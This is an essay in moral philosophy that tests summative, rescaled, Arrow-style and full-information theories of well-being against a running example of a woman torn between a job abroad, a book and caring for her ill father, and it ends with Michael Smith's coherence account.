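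Neither defence gives any sentiment authority over the others. Heathwood considers the complaint that some desires, such as those that advertising arouses, conflict with a person's "true self". He can make sense of this only as a conflict with many of her other desires, which the sum already counts. Harriet's wish to be rid of her sadistic desire would therefore count in proportion to its strength, with no extra weight for being a higher-order attitude. If the sadistic desire is strong enough, her life goes better for her when her co-worker suffers. Heathwood accepts results like this. He grants that a terrorist who delights in the suffering of children may be well off, and explains our revulsion by the other standards we apply to lives, such as virtue and dignity. Robert Noggle criticises actual-desire theories for counting desires that have too little to do with who a person is.

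### Adding up desires or ranking lives

Derek Parfit distinguished summative theories, which add up the desires a life satisfies, from global theories, which count only a person's desires about her life as a whole or a large part of it. In his example against summing, someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and you will always have one ready. Each morning adds a strong satisfied desire to the total, so a summative theory implies that the drug improves your life. Parfit thought few people would accept the offer. On a global theory, whether the drug improves your life depends on whether you want to live like that, not on the desires you satisfy each morning.

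But a global theory is of little use to Mara, whose preferences among the three lives open to her are circular. It also has trouble with people who have never formed a view of their lives as a whole, and with animals, which presumably can't. Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) argues that theories that equate well-being with life satisfaction give the same results as Parfit's global theory. If so, those theories also depend on attitudes toward one's life as a whole.

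Heathwood has another answer to the drug example. Parfit's addict seems merely disposed to take the drug and finds nothing appealing in it, so a summative theory could count only desires for things that truly appeal to people. This seems right about the drug, but it doesn't narrow down Mara's choice, since all three of her options appeal to her.

Summing also allows a person to prefer a life that is worse for her. Mara might want most of all to stay with her father even if staying would satisfy fewer of her desires overall, which is roughly how Heathwood explains self-sacrifice. One might go further and exclude desires that are not about her own good at all. Barrett suggests in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* that desires differ both in what a person wants and in whose sake she wants it for. If Mara's love is wholly for her father's sake, only ambition and independence bear on her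 welfare, and their scores add up to 10 for the job, 8 for the book and 3 for staying. Counting how many of those two sentiments favored each option left the job and the book tied, but adding their strengths puts the job first.

Heathwood nevertheless thinks the simple theory is probably false, because it counts desires about things too remote from a person's life, such as the recovery of a stranger she met once and never hears of again. Lukas, in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, argues that this objection is not a good enough reason to give up the theory.

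### Which scale to add on

With all three sentiments included again, Mara's raw strengths give the job 12, staying 9 and the book 8, so the job is best and there is no longer a cycle.

This assumes that a point of ambition is worth the same as a point of love. But ambition may score up to 10, and love only up to 6, merely because ambition is felt more intensely. To correct for this, one can rescale each sentiment's scores so that its least favoured option gets 0 and its most favoured gets 1. Ambition's scores are then divided by 10, love's by 6 and independence's by 4.

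| | Job abroad (A) | Book (B) | Stay near father (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw total | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| Ambition, rescaled | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Love, rescaled | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Independence, rescaled | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Rescaled total | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.75 |

Now staying is best and the job comes last. Only the units have changed, not Mara's feelings. Changing love's units alone can put staying ahead of the job. If a point of love is worth *k* points of anything else, the job scores 10 + 2*k* and staying scores 3 + 6*k*, so staying scores higher whenever *k* is above 1.75.

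Rescaling also has the odd result that adding an option can change the ranking of the others. Suppose Mara could also move into her father's house and give up all other work (D), which scores 10 on love and 0 on the other two sentiments. Love's scores must now be divided by 10 instead of 6, so the totals become 1.20 for the job, 1.40 for the book, 1.35 for staying and 1.00 for D. D comes last, but adding it puts the book ahead of staying, which previously had the highest total. The raw totals for the original three options would not change, which is an advantage of using them, but only if the raw numbers mean something.

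Mariqueo-Russell, in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, gives several reasons to doubt that how strongly a desire is felt is a good measure of its strength. People forget that they want to pay off a credit card, and while the desire is forgotten they feel nothing. The desire to keep one's job rarely feels like anything until the job is under threat. Mara's love for her father could easily go unfelt in the same way while he is well.

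A desire's strength might instead be how far it moves a person to act. But if Mara's choice determines how strong her love and ambition are, she can't use their strengths to decide what to choose. A defender can reply that she was already disposed to choose one way, and perhaps she was. But the experiments on bets suggest that such dispositions often vary with how someone words the question. If hers do, there would be several sets of strengths to add.

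Heathwood's formula also subtracts frustrated desires. If Mara takes the job and keeps wanting the other two lives, 17 points of desire go unsatisfied, and her life scores 12 − 17 = −5. Staying scores −11 and the book −13. The subtraction leaves the order unchanged, but all three lives look bad just because she had three attractive options. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, rejects this sort of counting for lives as a whole. He argues that missing out on a life one would have favoured less does not make one's actual life worse.

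### Arrow's theorem within one person

Since the scale causes so much trouble, one might try to do without it and combine only the order in which each sentiment ranks the options. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1951, rules this out for groups of voters. Steedman and Krause's 1986 result applies the same reasoning to a single person, with her criteria or sentiments in place of the voters. Once there are at least three options, a rule that always delivers a complete ordering has to break one of these four conditions:

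1. The rule works for any combination of rankings the sentiments might have.
2. If every sentiment ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
3. How two options compare overall depends only on how each sentiment ranks those two.
4. No single sentiment always gets its way regardless of the others.

Majority rule meets all four conditions, but it gives Mara a cycle. Always following ambition would give her an ordering but break the fourth condition. She could also award 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second. This breaks the third condition, because the points gap between two options can depend on the third option. In her case, the method also gives every option 3 points.

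Relaxing the first condition would help if people's sentiments never fell into patterns like Mara's, but there is little reason to expect this, since even quite ordinary criteria can produce the pattern. *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem* (Gaertner, 2018) describes an engineer who compares four designs by weight, power-to-weight ratio and cost. Three of the designs form exactly the same pattern as Mara's three options.

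We can relax the third condition if strengths are comparable between sentiments. The condition requires that other options make no difference to how two options compare, and that each sentiment contribute only its ranking of the two. Adding raw strengths meets the first requirement but not the second. Adding rescaled strengths meets neither, which is why D could change the winner. If love and ambition had separate scales with no common unit, doubling all of love's scores would be just another way of describing the same sentiments, but it would change the result for Mara from taking the job to staying.

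Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute about choosing between theories. Gaertner recounts that Samir Okasha applied Arrow's theorem to criteria such as accuracy and simplicity, and proposed avoiding its impossibility result by using richer information than rankings. Jacob Stegenga replied that in most interesting cases scientists have only rankings, with no common measure. Gaertner and Nicolas Wüthrich suggest grading every theory on every criterion using the same set of verdicts. Mara could likewise grade the job "excellent" for her ambition and staying "excellent" for her love, but she would then have to decide whether the two grades are worth the same.

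So adding up satisfied desires doesn't require a prior ordering, but it does require a common unit. A person who had such a unit would already have settled how much her sentiments weigh against one another, which is much of what Carlsmith thinks people lack.

### When wants depend on the life she leads

The calculation so far uses Mara's present strengths, but five years abroad would probably change what she wants. Bykvist shows that this can make a preference-based account contradict itself. His argument concerns attitudes to whole lives, where a positive number means that the person favours a life, a negative number that she disfavours it, and zero that she is indifferent. Applied to Mara, his case looks like this:

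| | Attitude to the life abroad | Attitude to the life near her father |
|---|---|---|
| If she goes abroad | 0 | −2 |
| If she stays | 8 | 6 |

Two principles seem almost indisputable for anyone who ties a person's good to her attitudes. The first is that a life is good for her if and only if she would favour it while living it. The second, which Bykvist calls Dominance, is that one life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led.

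By the first principle, the life abroad is not good for Mara, since she would be indifferent to it, and the life near her father is good for her. A life that is not good for her can't be better for her than one that is, so the life abroad is not better. But by Dominance it is better, because she would prefer it whichever life she led (0 > −2 and 8 > 6). The proof uses only the signs and the order within each row, so it requires no common unit across the two rows.

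Bykvist thinks better information would make Mara's two possible selves agree only where their desires are conditional on their own persistence, such as wanting to marry only if one would still want to be married. Ideals are usually not conditional in this way. Someone who values honesty wants to be honest in the future even if she no longer cares about it by then.

Dominance also brings back Mara's cycle in a new form. Suppose that abroad (A) she would rank the lives S, A, B, while writing the book (B) she would rank them A, B, S, and near her father (S) she would rank them B, S, A. Each ranking is orderly. But she would prefer A to B in both A and B, B to S in both B and S, and S to A in both S and A. Dominance therefore makes A better than B, B better than S, and S better than A.

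Bykvist gives up Dominance. He compares two lives by how much Mara would favour each one if she led it. In the table, this means comparing 0 with 6 along the diagonal, so staying is better for her. How she would feel about a life she wasn't leading is irrelevant. Heathwood's theory avoids the contradiction in a similar way, since it adds up the desires Mara would have within each life and does not imply that a life she prefers is better for her.

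A drawback of the diagonal view is that it can imply that staying is better for Mara even when both of her possible selves would rather she had gone. It also needs a common unit in most cases. Favouring a life ranks above being indifferent to it on any scale, but if she would favour both lives, we have to compare how strongly two different possible people favour their lives. Bykvist points out that such comparisons are commonplace, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath.

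Manipulation is a more worrying problem. If a new employer could brainwash Mara into adoring her job, the life abroad would score very well on the diagonal. Bykvist excludes such cases by assuming that all the attitudes in his model are already rational, autonomous and authentic. This sensibly isolates his puzzle, but an actual-desire theorist who makes the same assumption must say which attitudes qualify, which is the question of authority the theory was meant to avoid.

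### Strong desires that pass quickly

Desires vary in strength even within a single life, and Mariqueo-Russell objects to theories that weight a desire by its strength at the time it is satisfied. A driver in a rage may want to shout at another motorist more strongly than he has ever wanted to finish his book, but it is hard to believe that shouting does him more good. His desire to finish the book may also happen to weaken just before he writes the last page, and on these theories finishing it would then do him much less good than it would have done the day before.

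Heathwood can account for changes in a desire's strength while someone is getting what she wants. He treats each desire as lasting only an instant or a very brief interval, so a longer experience satisfies a series of them. Mariqueo-Russell replies that if each interval lasts a second, a 90-minute football match satisfies 5,400 desires, while reaching the summit of Everest may satisfy only one. On his view, the desire for the summit would have to be absurdly strong to count for as much as the match.

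His own proposal, the stability-adjusted desire theory, takes a desire's average strength over its lifetime and gives the desire more weight the longer the person has held it. Suppose Mara's ambition is at 10 only because the offer arrived this week, and its average strength is half that. Halving all of ambition's scores gives the job 7, the book 6 and staying 9, so staying is now best even on the raw scale. This seems like an improvement, since few people would advise her to move abroad because of one exciting week.

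Someone might object that Mara could then benefit from putting off whatever she wants, since an older desire counts for more. Mariqueo-Russell answers that most delays also frustrate her in the meantime, as when she is thirsty. Waiting doesn't frustrate a desire to climb Everest someday before she dies, and he finds it plausible that fulfilling that desire after twenty years would benefit her more. Another objection is that a desire that has grown steadily stronger counts for no more than one that has faded over the same range, if their average strengths and durations match. Mariqueo-Russell thinks that getting what one wants when the desire is at its peak often feels better, and that people usually have a standing desire for that feeling, so the theory can count the difference in those cases.

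It is harder to say how much extra weight each year should add. Mariqueo-Russell suggests multiplying a desire's average strength by its duration, with each further year adding less than the one before, so that weak old desires do not outweigh strong new ones. Many rates of decrease fit this description. If two of them rank Mara's options differently, her desires don't determine which is correct, and the theorist ends up choosing for her.

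The adjustment also requires knowing how old a desire is. Mara's desire for this job is a week old, but her ambition may go back to her schooldays. Whether those years count toward her desire for the job depends on whether that desire and the ambition are one desire or two.

### Desires that contain other desires

Adding raw strengths handles some problems of counting better than voting does. If Mara's independence is really two sentiments, its 4 points for the book might divide into 2 and 2, leaving the total unchanged. Rescaled totals can change, because each part gets a full range from 0 to 1. Dividing independence into three parts that rank the options as it did would raise the book's total to 3.40 and the total for staying to only 3.25, so the book would win.

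Overlapping desires are more difficult. If the hope of making her father proud lies behind both her ambition and the 2 points the job gets from love, the total of 12 counts that hope twice. Counting it once lowers the job's total to 10, just ahead of staying, and a slightly larger overlap would have put staying ahead.

Heathwood's restriction to basic desires removes the double counting if Mara wants the job as a means to her father's pride, but not if his pride is part of what she wants for its own sake. Bykvist distinguishes things that have value in the most basic way from wholes that are valuable only because they contain such things. A hedonist can call a holiday good because of its pleasures without counting the holiday as an additional good. An actual-desire theorist could likewise count only the smallest things Mara wants and ignore her desires for the wholes they make up.

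But people often want a combination more than they want its parts added together. Suppose Mara wants to work abroad with strength 3 and wants her father's blessing with strength 2, but wants the two together with strength 7. Counting only the parts gives 5, which is too little, and counting all three desires gives 12, which is too much. A better rule would count the parts and add the extra strength of the combination, which here is 2. This gives 7 if she gets both and 3 if she works abroad without his blessing.

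To apply this rule, Mara would need a definite strength of desire for every combination of the things she cares about. Three things can be combined in 7 ways, and ten in 1,023. If someone's desires for all these combinations had consistent strengths, their values would hardly be an unstructured mix of sentiments.

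## Full information: what a better-informed self would want

Adding up Mara's desires gave no firm answer, because the result depended on how many points of ambition a point of love is worth. A full-information theorist would say she is asking too early. On this view, what is good for her depends on what she would want if she knew the facts and could picture each option properly, and she doesn't yet meet either condition.

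Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who held that if a person fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option does more for her well-being. Sidgwick asked for a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting the desired thing would be like. Most later versions keep something like Sidgwick's forecast but differ over whose attitude to consult.

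### Which attitude to consult

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt tested desires by what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible, at times when they could affect what she wants. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or be produced by it. Brandt thought that people acquire many of their desires through conditioning, so repeated exposure to the facts could weaken a desire that began with a false belief or an untypical experience. He counted a desire that resisted the process as rational because facts and logic could not remove it. He used the desires the person herself would have at the end of the process.

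In "Facts and Values" (1986), Peter Railton holds that a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully and vividly informed and made no errors in reasoning. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls this informed self the Ideal Advisor. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, puts the idea as a question anyone could ask: what would my fully informed self have me pursue?

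The difference from Brandt matters when a person's ignorance is part of her situation. An informed Mara would not want a second opinion on her father's illness, because she would already know what the doctor would say. But she would want the actual Mara, who doesn't know, to get one.

*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 2009, first published in 1989) schematically defines a value as something we would tend to value in ideal conditions. Lewis took valuing a thing to be a higher-order attitude, desiring to desire it, and took the ideal conditions to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. So an addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't crave it does not value the drug, however strong the craving.

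These accounts can disagree about Mara. Suppose vivid exposure to the facts leaves her ambition at full strength, but she wishes she had less of it. Brandt would count the ambition in full. Lewis would not count success at work as one of her values. An adviser of Railton's kind might want her to keep the ambition because a person of her temperament would be miserable without it. A theorist therefore has to decide which of her attitudes has authority before considering any new facts.

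### Giving Mara the facts

Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, begins with changes of mind that seem obviously for the better. A thirsty man stops wanting what is in the glass when he learns it is poison. Someone who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting it when he learns the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. A philosopher thinking of becoming a lifeguard loses interest when he hears that lifeguards earn even less than philosophers. In each case, the person learns that what he wanted would not serve some purpose he already had.

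Mara could learn that the doctors were wrong and her father will be well by spring, in which case her love would give her much less reason to stay. Or she could learn that the job is mostly paperwork, in which case her ambition would give her less reason to take it. A single fact could even break her cycle. Suppose she learns that her father would be even prouder of the book than of the job, and this raises love's score for the book from 0 to 3. Love then ranks the options S, B, A, and a majority of her sentiments ranks the book above each of the alternatives.

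But the other ways of combining her sentiments do not agree that the book is best:

| | Job abroad (A) | Book (B) | Stay near father (S) | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals beaten by majority | 0 | 2 | 1 | Book |
| Raw total | 12 | 11 | 9 | Job |
| Rescaled total | 1.00 | 1.65 | 1.75 | Stay |

She has learned something important about her father, and the cycle is gone. But the rules now lead to different lives for her, and what she learned about him doesn't help decide which rule to use.

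Suppose instead that Mara learns everything about her three options, and it all confirms what she thought. The job is as demanding and well paid as advertised, and she would be good at it. The book would take two years and have a few thousand readers, some of whom would love it. Her father will live for three more years. A nurse could keep him comfortable without her, but he would be glad of her company most days. None of her sentiments rested on a mistake, so her original scores don't change and the cycle remains.

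Mara now knows exactly what she would give up by choosing each option, but she still can't say how many of those days with her father the job is worth. Learning more about the job, the book or the illness wouldn't settle that.

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith argues that Humeans should have expected this. A Humean, in this sense, thinks that a person can learn from facts about the world how to achieve her ends, but not which ends to have. If so, she can't work out from the facts she has now what to want for its own sake, or how to resolve a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake. Full information only gives her more facts, so it can't settle these questions either. Carlsmith suspects that idealizing subjectivism appeals to people partly because they confuse it with the much more familiar practice of correcting mistakes about means.

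That argument seems right about what follows from the facts. But facts can also *cause* a person to want something, and Brandt's test relies on this. Carlsmith describes a man called Denny, who knows that giving $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation would probably save several lives but is still inclined to spend the money on a grand piano. If he imagined more vividly what saving those lives means, he would give the money away without having learned anything new. Similarly, a week on her father's ward might leave Mara with no interest in the job, and then she would have her ranking.

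It is much less clear that she would have learned what is good for her. Allan Gibbard objected to Brandt that a sufficiently squeamish man might be unable to eat with other people if he vividly pictured what goes on inside them as they eat. Everything he pictures is true, but it would be an odd reason to think that dining with friends is bad for him. Vivid imagination also gives more weight to whatever is easy to picture, and a father in a hospital bed is easier to picture than the satisfaction of having written a good book. Carlsmith asks why a theorist should require vivid imagination at all, or prefer the desires people form when calm to those they form when worked up, and thinks that no fact about the world settles this.

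### Whether one mind could compare the lives

Rosati begins with choices between a religious life and a secular one, or between a life in the arts and a life in business. Such lives are hard to compare because people change as they lead them. Someone who spends twenty years in business will come to love and hate different things from the artist she might have been, and the comparison has to account for what both would love and hate.

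The informed self is supposed to be able to make such comparisons. Sobel recalls that he, Rosati, Loeb and David Velleman criticized full-information accounts around the same time, because they did not see how anyone could perfectly forecast every life open to a person. His 1994 version considers how one might try to give the informed self such a forecast.

Mara could learn about the hours, the money and the symptoms from reports and still not know what it is like to nurse a parent, if she has never done anything similar.

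So perhaps she has to live through each life in turn, but then the earlier lives would alter the later ones. In Sobel's example, someone who has sampled many of her possible first kisses can no longer experience one as a person who has never kissed anyone. Likewise, if Mara lives through her father's death before trying the job, she will try it as a bereaved woman, which is not the life the employer is offering her.

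One could make her forget each life before she starts the next and give back all the memories at the end. She would then experience each life without the influence of earlier ones, but she must still have some character when she compares them. If she has the character of the Mara who went abroad, she may remember the years of nursing as a long interruption. If she has the character of the Mara who stayed, she may find the career rather cold. If she has neither, she remembers both lives roughly as one remembers a novel, and it is hard to see why her preference between them should determine what is good for Mara.

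The objection is strongest against the idea that full information would rank *every* life a person could lead. Mara has only three to compare, and people often compare jobs or cities sensibly after trying two of them. Fifteen years after raising it, Sobel still thought informed-desire accounts the most plausible available, though he did not claim to have answered the objection. A rough forecast may well be enough when one option is much better than the others. But in Mara's case, giving her love somewhat more weight would rank staying above the job, and a comparison that depends on which character she happens to have at the end could easily be wrong by that much.

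### Galaxy Joe

Loeb's worry about authority is that, even if a mind could hold and compare all these lives, an ordinary person may have no reason to defer to it. In his opening examples, the person does have a reason. The thirsty man already wants to stay alive, and the news about the poison helps him do that. He can therefore endorse the change in what he wants by his present standards. But if the informed self acquired new ends while becoming informed, the actual person's standards may not support them.

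Rosati also doubts the authority of the informed self, for a different reason. According to Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati thinks full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivational system, and so cannot properly handle questions about what kind of person to be, because someone's ideals may conflict with what currently moves her. Beaulieu replies that a full-information theorist can treat these ideals as part of the motivational system. That seems fair, but it gives the informed self more to reconcile. If Mara has an ideal of being a daughter who stays, and this does not weaken her ambition, her informed self must reconcile the ideal with three sentiments that already conflict.

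Carlsmith presses the worry about authority by taking "full information" literally. No human brain could hold it, so he imagines galaxy Joe, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him its ideal world, in which complex patterns of light bounce between tiny mirror-like machines and compute something he has no concept of. It warily compares this to happiness. When he asks whether the thing is conscious, it replies that the closest short answer is probably no. He can create either this world or a world of happy puppies in the grass, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a mistake "of truly ridiculous severity".

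By hypothesis, Carlsmith would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. But a brainwashing victim would also agree with the brainwasher afterwards. And nobody can check that Carlsmith's original values are still in place, the way they could with Clippy.

Carlsmith also imagines a dog called Fido who, in principle, could be given more knowledge and intelligence until he too had a galaxy-sized brain. Few people would want to ask this enhanced Fido whether to put the actual Fido down. Carlsmith admits that this is more a hazy suspicion than a precise objection, and the cases differ in an obvious way, since people wonder what they would think if they knew more and dogs presumably don't. Still, someone who wonders this usually has in mind a few more facts and some time to think, which doesn't imply that she would defer to anything she could be turned into.

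Railton's version of the view works a little better than Brandt's, because the better-informed self needn't want the same things for Carlsmith that it wants for itself. It might love its mirrors and still want him to have his puppies, but only if it still cares about him in a way he would recognize.

A more promising reply is to require less information. Sobel notes that Lewis requires only completely accurate powers of imagination, not knowledge of every true proposition, and that Bernard Williams requires only that the agent have no false beliefs. Mara needs to know what her options would be like, and she does not need a vastly more powerful mind for that. But the theorist then has to say which information is relevant.

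If any information that would change a person's desires is relevant, the requirement includes some strange things. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too may think of it as brainwashing, but after reading it she would think of it as an insight. Restricting the information to facts about what her options would be like seems to exclude the novel, but it doesn't exclude another of his cases, in which people who spend time in machines that produce bliss come to regard machine time as the highest good because their brains get such a strong reward from it. Someone who has never tried the machine lacks information about what it is like. Giving her that information means putting her in the machine, and then she will rank it above everything else she cares about.

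### Learning the same facts in a different order

Much of what people value depends on the people and ideas they happen to encounter first. In Carlsmith's example, a man meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is into cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. If he had met someone else, he might have ended up with quite different values. Full information may not remove such accidents. Even a self that eventually reads every book and has every experience must do so in some order, and what it makes of the last book may depend on what it came to love while reading the first.

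A toy calculation shows how this could happen to Mara. Suppose she visits the office abroad and her father's ward, in either order. The first visit triples every score of the sentiment it arouses. By the second visit she is already leaning one way, so it raises the scores of the sentiment it arouses by only a quarter.

| Raw totals after both visits | Job abroad (A) | Book (B) | Stay near father (S) |
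|---|---|---|---|
| Office first, then ward | 32.5 | 16 | 10.5 |
| Ward first, then office | 18.5 | 9 | 21 |

She ends up with the same information either way. If she starts at the office, the job comes first and staying comes last, but if she starts on the ward, staying comes first.

The size of the effect is made up, but the students who rated job offers showed a milder version of it. Their ratings mostly returned to their earlier levels within a week, which gives full-information theorists some hope that a long enough process would remove the effects of order. But the students only imagined the jobs. An informed self that has to live through its options, or nearly so, would have much longer to become attached to them.

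A theorist could skip the process and ask directly what a fully informed Mara would want. Carlsmith doubts that this helps, because there may be many equally well-informed versions of a person who want very different things, and their being fully informed gives no reason to favour one over another. He allows that they might all agree, but this wouldn't completely reassure him. He can imagine an idea that takes hold of every version of him on the way to full information, whatever each does to avoid it, and that is still in some sense wrong. He notes that this fear is in tension with the Humean view that a fully informed mind could value anything.

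### Enoch's question and the conflicting desires

All this makes it more pressing to know why a subjectivist should consult an informed self at all. David Enoch thinks she has no good reason to, and Sobel sets out his argument as a dilemma. If a person's desires make things good for her, it is natural to count her actual desires, but this gives absurd results. Informed desires give better results, but the obvious reason for preferring them is the one that applies to the watch, that they better track an independent truth, and a subjectivist thinks there is no such truth to track.

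Enoch also doesn't think that giving the right answers is enough to justify the appeal to informed desires, because one could construct many different theories that give them. Lewis had pointed to the ordinary practice of trying to imagine an option more fully before trusting one's desire for it. Enoch replies that people do this because they believe, perhaps falsely, that values exist independently of their desires and that imagination helps to detect them. He concedes that a subjectivist who sets out to *revise* ordinary thinking about value is in a better position. This is quite a large concession because, as Sobel observes, Brandt, Railton, Williams and Lewis all offered their accounts more or less in that spirit.

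Some philosophers who give informed desires a central role seem to accept that desires can be judged against a good that doesn't depend on them. Sobel cites James Griffin, among others, as a defender of full-information accounts. Yet according to Shemmer's *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011), Griffin holds that it is reasonable to desire only what is desirable, valuable or good. On that view, more information helps for the same reason that charging the watch does, but the good no longer depends on desire.

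Sobel replies that only an accurately informed desire is really for the thing as it is. He supports this by comparing the idealization to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order. They can do this double-blind and without any idea of which flavour ought to win. The precautions do track something independent of her desires, namely what each flavour is like, but once she knows that, her liking settles which is her favourite.

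Sobel also doubts that philosophers chose full information in order to rig the results. Someone who wanted to do that would have picked a procedure whose results were easier to know.

This seems a good answer to Enoch where the only problem is a false or incomplete picture. Mara's choice lacks two features that make the ice cream test work. First, the testers can return the taster to roughly the same state between flavours, but nothing can return Mara to her present state after her father has died. This is the problem of the first kiss again, and Sobel accepts that an idealization loses this justification to the extent that it can't provide an accurate forecast. Second, the taster has only her liking to consult, while Mara has three desires. Once she is informed, each desire is for its object as it really is, so her ambition is for the actual job and her love is for her actual father. Since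 all three are equally accurate, accuracy can't give one priority over the others.

Sobel mentions another justification, which he thinks is further from what most subjectivists have had in mind. If reason's task is to find out what is true, then reason has shaped fully informed desires as much as it can shape any desire, and this makes them less arbitrary. But Mara's love and ambition may both be fully informed and still conflict.

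It also isn't obvious that everyone wants reason to have so much influence on their desires. Williams thought that any rational deliberator has a general interest in knowing the facts, but Carlsmith imagines a person with very little interest in the truth, who closes off inquiry and locks in comfortable falsehoods. In a less extreme case, Mara might reasonably prefer not to know the month in which her father will die. An adviser of Railton's sort could respect this by knowing the month and wanting her not to know it, but Brandt's test requires her to face it repeatedly before her desires count as rational.

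Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, points out that Sobel justifies only one part of idealization, and only in an account of welfare. Kauppinen finds a broader justification in Hume and Adam Smith. People who act on their immediate attitudes get results they themselves regard as bad, such as ill health, garish wallpaper or a broken marriage. So they learn to discount some responses and defer to others, and the ideal point of view is the one that most reliably avoids such results. On this account, a person informs her desires because uninformed ones tend to lead to choices that don't satisfy her for long, not because informed desires track an independent truth, as a watch tracks the time.

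Kauppinen's account has a real advantage for someone like Mara, because being torn between her options is itself a practical problem. To avoid frustrating herself in the long run, he thinks, a person should gather information, consider how her choices will affect the satisfaction of her future desires, and aim for coherence among her attitudes. So he can explain why she should try to resolve the conflict, which Sobel's appeal to accuracy can't do. (Dale Dorsey answers Enoch differently again, by requiring that the idealization preserve certain values the person already holds.)

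But it does not follow that one way of resolving the conflict is better than another. Reversing any one of the three preferences in Mara's cycle would make her preferences consistent. Her future desires might favor one reversal over the others, but she would have to compare the satisfactions of the woman who moved abroad with those of the woman who stayed, and she has no common unit for them. "By her own lights" is also ambiguous in her case, because out of ambition she most wants to avoid a decade of regret about the job, while out of love she most wants to avoid a phone call from the hospital when she is a day's flight away.

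Kauppinen also distinguishes several ideal points of view, each suited to a different kind of problem. The moral one belongs to an impartial spectator, and the prudential one to an adviser concerned with the person's own long-term interest. Perhaps the spectator would tell Mara to stay and the adviser would tell her to take the job. This would explain why she feels torn, but it wouldn't help her much, because Kauppinen describes no further point of view from which to weigh the two pieces of advice.

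His account does give her a reason to want her attitudes to fit together. Removing a cycle makes them only minimally coherent. Michael Smith requires much more coherence, perhaps enough to distinguish between her three consistent rankings.

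## Maximal coherence: Michael Smith's proposal

Mara can make her preferences consistent in three ways, and consistency alone gives her no reason to choose one over the others. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith asked for much more than consistency. He argued that a person has reason to do what she would want herself to do if she were fully informed and her desires formed a maximally coherent and unified set. If one of the sets Mara could reach from her present attitudes fits together better than all the others, it might settle her choice without anyone first deciding which of her sentiments has authority.

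### What coherence adds to information

Smith was mainly trying to solve a puzzle about morality. Strandberg (2024), in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, describes three claims that each seem true but are hard to combine. The claims are that moral judgments are beliefs about objective facts, that a rational person who judges an act right is motivated to do it, and that beliefs don't motivate anyone without a desire. Smith's solution was to treat the judgment that an act is right as a belief about what one would want if one were fully rational. Someone who believes she would want to keep a promise if she were fully rational, but has no desire to keep it, has attitudes that fit together badly. A rational person with that belief will also have the desire.

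Smith adapted his account of full rationality from Bernard Williams. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. For Williams, correct deliberation included finding means to one's ends and imagining the options properly. Smith thought Williams overstated the role of imagination. He held that when people deliberate, they gain and lose basic desires mainly by asking whether their desires are systematically justified.

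Like Railton, Smith treats the idealized self as an adviser. If a man has just been humiliated at squash and badly wants to hit his opponent with the racket, his rational self would want him to leave the court rather than walk over and shake hands.

### Adding general desires to justify specific ones

The blog post *Coherence and Rational Desires* (2005) quotes Smith's description of systematic justification. A person starts with the many desires, both specific and general, that don't derive from a more general one. She then asks whether adding a more general desire would explain and justify them. If the enlarged set is more coherent and unified, it is rationally preferable to the old one, and she has reason to acquire the new desire.

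Suppose Mara wants to phone her father every evening, wants to visit an aunt who is losing her sight, and once wanted to sit with a friend through chemotherapy. A general desire to be with people she loves when they are ill would tie these together. It would also give her new desires, such as a desire to visit a sick cousin she has been avoiding. Other desires might fit so badly with the enlarged set that she would lose them. Smith thought that a person who kept revising her desires in this way could end up with a very different and more rational set.

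In one of Smith's examples, a person thinks three foods taste equally good but wants to eat only two of them. Unless the third food differs in some other way, excluding it is arbitrary, and wanting all three would make more sense.

In *Converging on values*, Hubin (1999) raises a doubt with a similar case. He imagines wanting strawberries, raspberries and oranges, but not blackberries or tangerines. Wanting all the berries and no citrus fruit would be tidier, but Hubin asks what mistake he is making by having the desires he has. It is hard to find one. Smith's eater does seem to be making a mistake, but only because she already believes that the foods taste equally good, so her desires don't match her opinion of them. Without an opinion like that, untidy desires may not involve any mistake.

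*Coherence and Rational Desires* uses Smith's method against someone who cares about his friends but not about strangers. He can't point to a relevant difference between the two groups, so his desires would be more unified if he cared about everyone. But the blogger admits that a person can also remove an arbitrary distinction by caring about fewer people. A Klansman who cares only about white people could become consistent either by extending that concern or by losing it. Anyone who appeals to unity therefore needs a further reason to favour adding desires over dropping them.

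### Whether rational people would want the same things

Smith expected fully rational people to end up with the same desires, and he thought that if they would not, nobody has any reasons. On his view, Mara's reasons would be arbitrary if they depended on the accident that she is ambitious, and he wrote that "arbitrariness, as such, always undermines normativity". Every possible being that deliberated correctly would have to agree, because agreement among actual human beings might depend on a lucky fact about human nature.

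Smith was optimistic because he believed that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has helped to end disputes that once seemed hopeless. He thought the best explanation was that people are converging on moral truths that reflection alone can reveal, though not easily.

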